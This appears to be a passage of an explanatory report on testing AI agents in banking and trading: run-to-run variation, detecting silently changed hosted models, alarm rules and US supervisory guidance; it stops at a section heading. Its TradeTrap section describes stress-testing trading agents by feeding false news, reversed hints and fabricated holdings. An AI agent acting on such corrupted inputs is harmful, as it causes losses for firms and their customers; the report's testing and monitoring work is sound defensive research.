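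A log that kept only tool names would miss much of the variation between runs. For Claude Sonnet 5, agreement falls from 66.9% to 45.0% when the arguments are compared as well. In data-operations case DQ-003, the agent used the same tools on different runs but gave them different arguments, and so retrieved different evidence. The agent's reference lookup takes a field name and a value. If one run looks up a security's ticker and another its currency, both logs contain the same tool name, but the agent has learned different facts. An auditor with only the names could not tell which facts supported the decision.

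The July tests had equal run counts and better records, but only 44 of Claude Sonnet 5's 50 data-operations cases remained after exclusions, one below the minimum Khatchadourian had set in advance. If complicated runs were more likely to have incomplete records, the exclusions could make the agents look more consistent than they were. Both models also ran at their providers' default settings, so the tests don't show how much of the variation a bank could remove.

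### Missing calls and cancelling gaps

Path agreement measures only whether the records match, so it can be high even when they all lack the same thing. In September 2026, Khatchadourian tested this with two small models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B, on a local machine. Each model handled eight cases three times, for 48 runs in all. He then copied the records and deleted the same calls from every repetition of a case, and agreement remained perfect.

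A logging fault could have the same effect at a bank. If the software failed to record any sanctions searches, the records of repeated runs would still match, and an auditor might conclude that the agent never searched the list.

Khatchadourian tried two ways to find deleted tool calls. The first compared each record with a list of the tools the case required. In each set of damaged copies, it flagged 24 of the 48 runs but missed the other 24, where the deleted calls were optional. The second compared the agent's record with a separate one kept by the software that executed the calls. It flagged every deletion and raised no false alarms on the intact records.

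The second method is easy to adopt, but it was tested under favourable conditions. Both records came from the same running program, so a fault in that program could remove a call from both. A bank would get stronger evidence from a record that the agent's software cannot affect, such as the sanctions provider's own log. The test also did not measure how often real systems lose calls, since Khatchadourian deleted them on purpose.

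The same 48 runs contained an error that complete records could not prevent. In case CAP-08, the rule required escalation when two amounts differed by $10 or more. They differed by $20, but Granite returned "investigate" on all three runs. Its decision agreement and path agreement were both perfect, so someone had to apply the rule to the amounts to find the mistake.

Averages can also hide differences that individual cases reveal. A common summary is the gap between decision agreement and path agreement, which is positive when the decisions are steadier than the paths. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap averaged 0.0 percentage points over the two original tasks, but this does not show that the model repeated its path whenever it repeated its decision.

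Data-operations cases DQ-011 and DQ-040 contradict this. In one case, all eight runs reached the same decision but one used the tools in a different order, a gap of +12.5 points. In the other, all eight runs used the same order but one reached a different decision, a gap of −12.5 points. The two gaps cancel in the average. Counting the cases of each type would keep both visible, and a reviewer could look for a skipped check in the first case and an unstable judgment in the second.

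### Which differences matter?

Khatchadourian's experiments measure how often paths differ, but not whether the differences would harm a bank or its customers. The cases are synthetic, and no independent expert has judged which paths were acceptable. The experiments count reordered steps and missing steps equally as deviations. Yet an agent that reads the customer's profile before the risk score in one run and after it in another has probably done the same work, while an agent that sometimes omits the sanctions search may have broken the bank's policy.

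*Skill Roulette* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on which level is most informative. Yagubyan tested six models on 19 tasks, using tools that always returned the same simulated results. Models that used tools in a more consistent order also tended to do the tasks correctly, but consistent arguments were not significantly associated with correctness. With only 19 tasks, the experiment may have missed a real association. It also can't show that arguments are unimportant in finance, where searching the sanctions list for the wrong person defeats the purpose of the search.

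A language model could judge whether a difference matters. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses a second model to read the records of two runs and judge whether they reached the same outcome for the purposes of the task. The score is the share of repeated runs judged equivalent to the original. This avoids penalising a harmless change of order, but the judge may itself give different answers on different days. For this reason, Khatchadourian rejects language-model judges for the related task of checking an agent's claims against its evidence. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* also compares outcomes, so a run that skipped a mandatory check could still pass if its outcome was the same.

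*DFAH-Bench* instead proposes that people review the differences and sort them into documented harmless variation, possible control failures and unresolved cases. Khatchadourian has not tested whether reviewers would agree or how long the work would take. At the rates in his July tests, reviewers would have to look at most cases, since the full paths varied on at least 73% of them for GPT-5.6 Terra and 82% for Claude Sonnet 5.

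A bank can reduce that work by choosing how strictly to compare each tool's calls. For a mandatory check such as the sanctions search, it can require the call on every run, with the right person's name in the arguments. For background lookups, it can usually ignore the order. Calls that change a record or move money need an exact match on their arguments, even when the final labels agree. For example, two data-operations runs may both return "fix automatically" while one writes a price of $10.50 into the database and the other writes $105.

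## How far do trading agents diverge on the same market data, or nearly the same?

What a trading agent can do today depends on what it bought or sold yesterday, so one different decision can make two runs diverge for weeks, even if they receive the same prices throughout. When two runs of an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts disagree, the difference usually affects only one alert.

### Ten runs on the same bitcoin prices

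In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) had six language models trade bitcoin on daily prices from 2025. Each day, the model received the past 30 days' prices and trading volumes, plus common indicators such as moving averages, and answered "buy", "hold" or "sell". Buying put all the money into bitcoin, selling turned all of it into cash, and holding left the position unchanged. The models could not borrow, and trades cost nothing. Each model traded through the year five times at temperature zero and five times at 0.7, with the same prompt and data.

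| Model | Agreement on actions, temperature 0 | Agreement on actions, temperature 0.7 | Days when all five runs matched, temperature 0 | Returns, temperature 0 | Returns, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 88% | 60% | −20% to +5% | −15% to +10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 81% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% | 68% | 46% | −40% to +10% | −30% to −10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 71% | 34% | −30% to +10% | −30% to +10% |
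| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 73% | 12% | −40% to −10% | −40% to +20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 59% | 4% | −50% to about zero | – |

The return ranges are approximate, and some figures differ between paragraphs of the paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement at temperature 0.7 also appears as 79%, and the top of DeepSeek's return range at temperature zero also appears as +40%.

The paper describes most of the agreement figures as averages over pairs of runs, but they are too high for that. When one of five runs differs from the rest, four of the ten pairs don't match. GPT-5.2's runs differed on 40% of days, so at least 16% of its pairs must have differed, but the reported agreement implies only 12%. The figures fit decision agreement, the share of runs that took the most common action.

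Much of GPT-5.2's 88% decision agreement comes from rarely trading, since it answered "hold" on about 80% of days. If five runs chose at random each day, with an 80% chance of "hold" and 10% each for "buy" and "sell", their decision agreement would average about 80%, and all five would match on a third of days. GPT-5.2 did better than that.

No model repeated itself exactly at temperature zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest rounding errors as one cause. Another possible cause is noise in mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only some of their parts and may not use the same parts every time. Lowering the temperature did not reliably narrow the range of returns. DeepSeek's actions agreed more often at temperature zero than at 0.7, but its returns varied more. With only five runs, though, one unusual run can determine how wide the range is.

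### How one early difference grows

Two runs can agree on most actions and still end with very different returns, because the effect of "hold" depends on what the agent already owns. Suppose an agent puts all its money into bitcoin on the first day of run A but stays in cash in run B. In both runs it then chooses "hold" for nine days, while the price rises by 10%. The runs match on nine of ten decisions, but the agent gains 10% in run A and nothing in run B.

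Actions can also differ when their effect is the same. If both runs already own bitcoin, "buy" and "hold" have the same effect in this experiment, but a comparison of actions counts them as a mismatch. A check on a trading agent should therefore compare positions as well as actions. In the example of A and B, comparing positions would show that they held different assets on all ten days.

Many agents also receive their own account data before each decision. Run A, whose account would then show a profit, might sell to secure it, while run B, which would hold only cash, might buy at the higher price. From that point, the two runs have different inputs, although the market data are the same.

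Showing an agent its history can also make its trading more consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that models often bought just after selling, or sold just after buying. Prompts that listed earlier actions or set a minimum holding period did not fully stop these reversals.

Their preferred remedy is to have the model write a trading rule as a program, which ordinary software then runs. A given program always makes the same trades on the same prices. For 270 requests, the models wrote 16,200 programs, half at each of two temperatures, and each model's average results at the two temperatures were nearly the same. These averages can hide large differences on a single request, and a model asked twice may still write two different programs. But a firm can test and approve one program and keep using it, which it cannot do if it asks the model for a new decision each day.

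### Retraining with the same seed

Trading systems other than language models also diverge. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained 100 versions of a neural network, each from a different seed, to divide money among 103 Taiwanese stocks by trial and error. Each day, a network gave every stock a weight, and the simulation invested in the 15 with the largest weights. The researchers tested the networks on prices from January 2025 to July 2026.

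Five training runs of the network with the same configuration, seed and device produced test results ranging from 83 percentage points below a passive benchmark to 307 points above it. This range was 70% as wide as the range across all 100 seeds. The market rose steeply in this period, which made the gaps larger. Buying equal amounts of all 103 stocks and holding them would have returned 240%.

Lin and colleagues checked that the same seed produced exactly the same starting network, so the differences arose during training. They attribute them to the order of the GPU's arithmetic, which the software can vary between training runs. (Thinking Machines Lab's finding that GPU timing normally doesn't matter concerned finished models producing answers.) The limit of 15 stocks may amplify tiny rounding errors, though the researchers did not measure this. If an error swaps the 15th and 16th stocks,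 the network holds a different portfolio and learns from a different result, and this can happen many times in 1,200 rounds of training. The researchers note that fixing the order of arithmetic makes each seed's results repeatable and training somewhat slower, but different seeds would still give very different results.

A firm that retrains its trading network every quarter may get a very different system, even with the same code, data and seed. It would have to test each new network as if it had never approved the old one. It could avoid this problem by continuing to use one trained network.

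Returns can also exaggerate how differently two systems trade. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained pairs of networks from the same starting point to imitate a simple rule. On an average day, the two networks in a pair shared about 13.7 of their 15 stocks, but their returns differed by as much as 311 points.

### Six models in a live market

Alpha Arena was a public contest in which language models traded real money. Its organiser, Nof1, reports in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that six models received $10,000 each, the same instructions and the same numerical market data on six cryptocurrencies, but no news. Every two to three minutes, each model could open a position, close one or do nothing. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a rising price (going long) or a falling one (going short). Traders can use leverage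 to take a position worth more than the money they put up.

The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. The profits, losses and trade counts below come from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, the position sizes come from AI World, and the rest comes from Nof1.

| Model | Profit or loss | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 | Largest positions |
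| DeepSeek V3.1 | +$489 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 | Almost never went short; 38 trades |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 | Often went short; held positions longest in trial runs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 | Often went short; smaller positions; 238 trades |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 | Often went short; smaller positions |

After the first trades, the models' inputs were no longer identical, because each prompt also described the model's own account. One trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how quickly accounts could diverge. On 19 October, with about $10,300 in its account, the model used leverage to buy bitcoin worth about $67,000. Less than 16 hours later, a price rise of only 2.6% had produced a gain of $1,756, or 17% of the account's value when the model bought. A second run that declined this trade would have had much less money for its next trade.

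The model held the position through 443 consecutive decisions. Its prompts repeated the plan it had made when it bought, including the prices at which it would take a profit or accept a loss. This is only one trade, but it suggests that a written exit plan can help prevent the rapid reversals that Zhang and colleagues saw.

### A trading style or a lucky run?

The final ranking is weak evidence of which model trades best. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated a strategy that traded the same assets at random, with similar leverage and frequency. By late October, two of the six models had more than doubled their money, but about 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model had by then. Among six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do this well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The models' profits vanished soon afterwards, and four of the six finished with a loss.

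The evidence that the models differ in style is stronger than the evidence that they differ in skill. They made thousands of decisions, and Nof1 saw recurring patterns in several trial runs before the season. But the decisions were not all independent, since Claude's 443 decisions to keep its bitcoin all belonged to one trade. The season also covered just over two weeks of one market, so a model that often went short may have done so out of habit or in response to prices in those weeks. Each model ran only once in the season, so we can't tell whether a second GPT-5 would have traded more like the first or more like Claude.

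Repeated runs can show how much each model's results vary from run to run. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) had four Claude models build forecasting programs from the same data on futures contracts. They ran each model five times on each of ten prompts and scored each run by how well its forecasts matched the contracts' later ranking by return.

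On seven of the ten prompts, the choice of model explained less than half of the variation in scores. On the most detailed prompt, it explained 18%, and the spread among runs of the same model was about twice the spread between the models' averages. On a prompt that required a particular forecasting method, it explained 71%. Whether models really differ can therefore depend on the task. The largest spreads came from a few runs that did far worse than the rest, which a test with one or two runs per model could easily miss.

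The same study tested agents over four rounds in which they bet virtual money on their own forecasts. Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 returned 20.2% on average, compared with 2.2% for agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these figures are averages over repeated runs, they are better evidence of a difference between models than Alpha Arena's results, which came from one account per model. However, no agent in the study traded in a real market.

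Repeated live trials would be better still, because a language model may remember past prices from its training data. ForkLog reported that Alpha Arena's organiser planned to test several prompts and versions of each model in the next season. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the organiser was still preparing that season in May 2026, and noted that such contests tend to be short. Copies of a model that trade in the same live market can also move prices for each other, so their results are not fully independent.

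### Changes that should and should not matter

Nof1 also found that seemingly trivial changes to the prompt greatly affected the models' behaviour. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, can reveal this weakness, which exact replays miss because they never change the prompt. The tester alters a case in a known way and checks whether the decision changes as it should, much as Torres and colleagues did with money-laundering alerts.

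| Change to the case | Required effect on the decision | When the rule does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Rename an internal reference number | None | The number carries information, such as the branch that opened the account |
| List the same fields in a different order | None | The order has a meaning, as in a price history |
| Write $1,000 as 100,000 cents | None | The tester forgot to change the unit |
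| Reverse a price move from up to down | An agent that must follow the trend no longer buys | The policy also allows purchases for other reasons |
| Double the trading volume | A borrowing limit set at a quarter of the volume doubles | Another rule caps the limit |

The third column matters because a badly chosen rule produces false alarms. For example, renaming a company can change a language model's decision for a valid reason if the model's training data included relevant facts about the real company. Bencsik and colleagues hid the names of the futures contracts for this reason.

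Some decisions will change even if the tester changes nothing, so the tester also needs to repeat the original cases. Suppose a trading agent must buy after a week of rising prices and otherwise stay in cash. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the tester runs 200 cases once, then reruns each one in four ways.

| Second run | Decisions that should change | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
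| Exactly the same text | 0 | 12 (6%) |
| Reference numbers renamed | 0 | 13 (6.5%) |
| Fields reordered | 0 | 30 (15%) |
| Price move reversed | 200 | 150 (75%) |

Renaming the reference numbers had no clear effect, since it changed only one more decision than plain repetition did. Reordering the fields changed 18 more than plain repetition, a difference of 9 percentage points across 200 cases. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from roughly 3 to 15 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Without the plain repeats, the tester would have attributed all 30 changes to the new order.

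When the price move was reversed, 50 decisions stayed the same, which broke the rule. The other 150 changed, but not necessarily all because of the price. An agent that ignored prices completely would still have changed about 12 decisions by chance, and the tester would have counted these as passes.

### Four ways to write the same banking request

Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* applied this method to gates, the checks that must approve an action before an agent carries it out. The agent was a customer-service assistant at a simulated bank. When it proposed a change to the bank's records, a gate returned "allow", "review" or "block". The paper compared a gate that used DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, a language model that wrote out its decision, with one that used Jev, a service that selects from a fixed list of answers and gives a probability for each.

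He prepared four versions of each of 44 proposals: the original, one with renamed tool-call identifiers, one with reordered fields and extra spaces, and one with both changes. None of these changes altered the facts of the case. Each gate judged every version three times, for 1,056 requests in all.

For each gate, Khatchadourian calculated how often a rewritten request got a different answer from the original, then subtracted how often the gate's answers to the original differed from one another. The table shows how much larger this excess was for the Jev gate than for the DeepSeek gate.

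| Change | Cases with complete results | Jev's excess minus DeepSeek's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers renamed | 38 | +0.9 points | −7.0 to +9.7 |
| Fields reordered, spaces added | 40 | +8.3 points | 0.0 to +17.5 |
| Both | 40 | +10.0 points | +0.8 to +20.0 |

These figures compare the two gates but do not show how often either one broke the rule. A difference of 10 points could mean an excess of 10% for Jev and none for DeepSeek, or 25% and 15%. The evidence that Jev is more sensitive is also weak. The intervals are wide, and Khatchadourian could not run the significance tests he had planned because eight requests produced no usable decision. The results do not show which gate was right more often, because nobody had determined the correct answers.

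Still, the test is worth copying, because a bank could easily make such a change by accident, for instance through a software update that writes the same fields in a different order. The bank could run the test before installing the update, with more cases and separate results for each gate.

### Faults in one part of an agent

Other faults change the facts an agent receives. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) corrupted one part of a trading agent at a time and compared the result with a normal run. They tested an adaptive agent, which decides which tools to use and when, and a procedural agent, which follows a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US stocks on one month of historical prices, without fees.

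| Corrupted part | Fault | Adaptive agent's return, normal → faulty | Procedural agent's return, normal → faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | False stories | 11.59% → 5.26% | No matching normal run; 5.83% with the fault |
| Instructions | Reversed hints about direction | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| Stored history | Trades that never happened | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| Reported holdings | Wrong number of shares | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

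The adaptive agent reacted more strongly than the procedural agent to faulty information and instructions. With the reversed hints, it made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had nearly all its money in a single stock. The procedural agent's fixed steps kept its positions small and spread out, so the same fault did less damage.

Those fixed steps did not protect the procedural agent when its reported holdings were wrong. The software kept listing shares the agent had already sold, so the agent sold them again and again. This built up a large short position in a rising market, and the agent ended the month with about $1,929. The adaptive agent had the opposite error. The software reported that it owned none of one stock, so it kept buying more. Because the market was rising, the extra shares increased its return, and anyone who judged the agent by its profit would have missed the fault.

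Each result is a single return, so the smaller gaps may be partly due to chance. Given the spread that Zhang and colleagues found among identical runs, a fall from 0.91% to 0.57% is weak evidence of a real effect. The 61% loss is more convincing because the trade record shows how the repeated sales caused it.

A fault can also outlast the bad data. In another test, the adaptive agent received false prices that showed Microsoft and Apple shares down by about 60%. It bought both, then sold everything the next day when the prices returned to normal. A day later, it made its decision as if it still owned nine Apple shares.

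Replays on the same corrupted inputs would have missed these faults, but the experiment also kept a separate, correct record of executed trades. Software that compared the reported holdings with this record before each order could have stopped the procedural agent at the first repeated sale. Yan and colleagues recommend that trading systems verify their state and check their parts against one another.

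## How can one tell that a model has changed since it was approved?

An agent's live decisions can shift because its cases have changed, even if the agent has not. Rerunning old cases and comparing the new decisions with the original ones shows whether the agent has changed.

A bank can check for changes routinely by keeping a frozen test set, a fixed collection of cases that it runs through the agent on a schedule, such as every night. It has to freeze everything the agent reads, including retrieved documents, tool responses and any date in the instructions. When the bank approves the agent, it runs each case several times and stores the most common decision as the reference for that case. It also needs a baseline, which is the number of cases where the decision differs from the reference on a normal day because of run-to-run variation.

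### Counting changed decisions

The simplest test statistic is the number of cases whose decision differs from the reference. If a bank reruns 100 frozen cases each day, and each has an independent 2% chance of differing when the model has not changed, an alarm set at six or more differences will go off falsely on about 1.5% of days. If the model then changes and the average number of differences rises from two to six, the alarm has a 56% chance of going off on any given day. Each test takes 100 agent runs.

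Repeating one case many times can still miss a substantial change in a model. Khatchadourian and Franco compared their sets of 16 runs with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a split at least as uneven would be if the true rates were the same. If all 16 reference runs agreed, at least five of 16 new runs would have to differ for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. A bank could therefore overlook a model that now gives a different answer a quarter of the time.

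*KBF* (2026) uses a similar count on factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge to catch resellers who quietly substitute a cheaper model. The method compares new answers with stored ones and uses a binomial test to judge whether the result falls outside a preset limit.

### Comparing the range of answers

A count of decisions misses any change that has not yet altered a decision. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the answers themselves with a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. They collected several old and several new answers to each prompt. For each pair of answers, they counted the positions that held the same token, then calculated:

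distance = (average match among old answers) + (average match among new answers) − 2 × (average match between old and new)

Suppose two old answers typically match at 30 of 50 positions, as do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match at only 24. The distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12, whereas an unchanged model would give about zero. To check whether chance could explain the 12, the software can repeatedly shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 12 or more, the test reports a change.

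With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in summer 2024, and eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models. Each audit cost less than $1.

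For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares tool choices instead of text. Its statistic is the sum of the squared differences between the old and new shares of each choice. For example, an agent might have started with the sanctions search on 80% of runs and the customer profile on 20%. If the shares are now 60% and 40%, the statistic is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. This could reveal a change in the steps the agent takes even if its decisions stay the same.

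A later method needs far fewer requests because it chooses its prompts carefully. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. These near-ties make the model's output hard to repeat, but they also make the model easy to monitor, because even a small change to it can break them. To find such prompts, the researchers sent random inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one for 78% of the 131 hosted models they searched.

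Each test sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the answers with 50 stored ones per prompt. If a prompt's two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same answer all three times on about one prompt in four, but on all five prompts in only about one test in 1,000. The researchers monitored 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public change log confirmed one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters began going to a different model with 14 billion.

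A bank that runs its own model on a batch-invariant server can use an even simpler test. If the same prompt produces different text at temperature zero, the model, the hardware or the software has changed.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some providers reveal the probabilities of the leading candidates for each token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and requested one token in reply. They averaged the logarithm of each candidate's probability over ten requests. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new figures, and random shuffling again shows whether this difference is larger than chance would produce.

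The researchers compared this method with Model Equality Testing and with a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They made 290 altered versions of five small models, and some versions differed from the original by only one step of further training. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that the statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one; guessing would score 0.5. The last row comes from the 2026 study, which used nine models and a wider range of changes, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

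| Method | Requests per hour | Cost per year at GPT-4.1 prices | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 100 | $332 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | $146 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) |
| Token probabilities | 1 | $0.14 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) |
| Nearly tied prompts | 15 | $2.20 | 0.9 |

Model Equality Testing does worse here than in its original tests, probably because many of the changes were much smaller. The intervals for token probabilities and the algebra questions overlap, so the experiment does not show which detects more changes overall. The difference in cost is beyond doubt, but only 23% of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned probabilities.

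The researchers also monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per model per year, but could not confirm any of them. Of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

A test this sensitive can also react to changes that don't matter to a bank. In one of the 37 cases, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial software change. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as a cheap first alarm that triggers a fuller investigation. A bank could check the probabilities every hour and run its frozen cases whenever they shift.

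### When to raise the alarm

A small but lasting rise in changed decisions may not stand out on any single day. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the daily excess:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

Here x(t) is the number of changed decisions on day t, and k is a daily allowance, often set halfway between the normal level and the level the bank wants to detect. On a normal day x is below k, so S falls back towards zero. The maximum keeps S from going negative, since a long quiet period could otherwise push it so far below zero that a later change would be hidden.

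In the example, two of 100 decisions normally change, and the bank wants to detect a rise to six. It sets k = 4 and h = 8. If exactly six decisions change each day after the model changes, S grows by two a day:

| Day after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The alarm comes on the fifth day, because S must exceed 8 and only equals 8 on the fourth. Real counts vary around six, so the alarm may come a few days earlier or later.

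A lower h shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. The next table compares four rules, again assuming that each decision changes independently.

| Alarm rule | Average wait after a rise to six | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more changes in one day | 1.8 days | 65 days |
| Eight or more changes in one day | 4.0 days | 3 years |
| CUSUM, k = 4, h = 4 | 3.1 days | 6.6 years |
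| CUSUM, k = 4, h = 8 | 5.1 days | Over 1,000 years |

With h = 4, CUSUM is faster and gives fewer false alarms than waiting for a day with eight changes. A threshold of h = 8 seems higher than necessary unless a false alarm would be very expensive. In practice, false alarms will be more frequent than in the table if changes cluster, for example when heavy server load affects many cases on the same night.

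Repeated testing also makes ordinary significance levels misleading. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on one day in 20 when nothing has changed, or about 18 times a year. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so a year of daily tests allows 0.014% per day. In the example, the bank would then raise an alarm only at ten or more changes, and would catch a rise to six on 8% of days. CUSUM avoids much of this loss of detection power because it combines evidence from several days, and the bank can set h according to the rate of false alarms it will accept over the whole period.

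An alarm doesn't show whether the model got worse. To find out, the bank has to judge the new decisions in the cases that changed, which is easier if experts have agreed on the right answers beforehand.

### Three faults in Claude, August 2025

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) describes three server faults that made some answers from the company's Claude models worse in August 2025, although it had not meant to change the models.

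| Fault | Began | Corrected | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | From 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting produced stray text, such as Thai words in English answers | 25 August | 2 September | Some answers from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| A software fault sometimes discarded the most likely token | 25–26 August | 4–12 September | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

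Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not tell their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. It started correcting the first fault 30 days after the fault began. The delay would probably have been longer without a routine change on 29 August that sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

Anthropic's ordinary evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores barely fell. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. The discarded-token fault appeared only with certain batch sizes, and the same prompt could work one time and fail the next. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on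 the systems that serve customers.

A bank's frozen set might have missed the first fault too. Even if every misdirected request had changed a decision, a rate of 0.8% would have raised the daily count from 2 to about 2.8, still below the allowance of 4. With 1,000 cases a day, the count would have risen from 20 to about 28, and a CUSUM with k = 24 would have grown by four a day on average. At the peak rate of 16%, 100 cases would have been enough to raise an alarm the same day, if the bank had run them during the bad hours.

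Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same faulty server. An agent that makes a dozen calls in one conversation could therefore have received mostly faulty responses while most other agents received normal ones. This is a reason to spread the frozen cases over the day and over separate conversations, rather than send them all at midnight.

Newer tests target faults that affect only part of the traffic. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a few hundred requests to detect when another model was answering 10% of requests, and their test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services they tried. But the auditor has to score answers locally, so the test suits open models better than Claude, whose weights are not public.

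A bank that uses an agent has to run its frozen cases through the whole agent, including the instructions and tools, and not just the model. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, Anthropic traced new complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected. A bank that had built its agent on the affected software but tested only the underlying model would have missed the problem.

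### What US bank supervisors expect

The three federal bank supervisors in the US issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026, replacing a version from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or market conditions change. How often a bank does this depends on the model and its importance. Sound practice includes checking that models bought from vendors remain accurate, reliable and fit for purpose.

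The listed changes all occur outside the model. A frozen test set instead keeps the inputs fixed to check whether the model itself has changed. It can't show that an unchanged model has become unsuitable for new customers or a new kind of fraud, so a bank also needs to compare recent decisions with what later happened.

The guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, which the supervisors call new and rapidly evolving. It says only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such systems. The guidance is not enforceable and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

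In November 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, and its sixteen components include performance monitoring and testing. OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider the consequences of a failure rather than how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

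The OCC's framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Neither federal document requires a bank to rerun frozen cases on its agents. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, published a separate list of questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

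## Can forecasts be checked for contradictions before the outcome is known?

A bank may wait a year or more to learn how good its loan default forecasts were, but it can check them for contradictions on the day it makes them. Suppose an agent gives a borrower an 8% chance of defaulting by June and a 6% chance of defaulting by December. Any default by June is also a default by December, so the December probability cannot be lower, and at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

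### The arithmetic of related forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) derives ten checks from the rules of probability. Six of them appear below with invented examples. The other four apply the same arithmetic to questions of the form "A or B" and to chains of three events.

| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Default 50%, no default 60% |
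| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability | "Misses a payment" 4%, "fails to pay on time" 9% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | Default by June 8%, by December 6% |
| And | Two events together are no likelier than either alone | Firm X defaults 3%, X and Y both default 5% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | Recession 30%, default if recession 10%, both 6% instead of 3% |
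| Expected evidence | The overall probability is the weighted average over the possible cases | Recession 30%, default 10% with it and 2% without, 8% overall instead of 4.4% |

The forecasts must be about the same event and use the same information. If the agent makes the June forecast on Monday and the December forecast on Thursday, good news on Wednesday could explain why the December figure is lower.

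### Measuring a contradiction by the profit it offers

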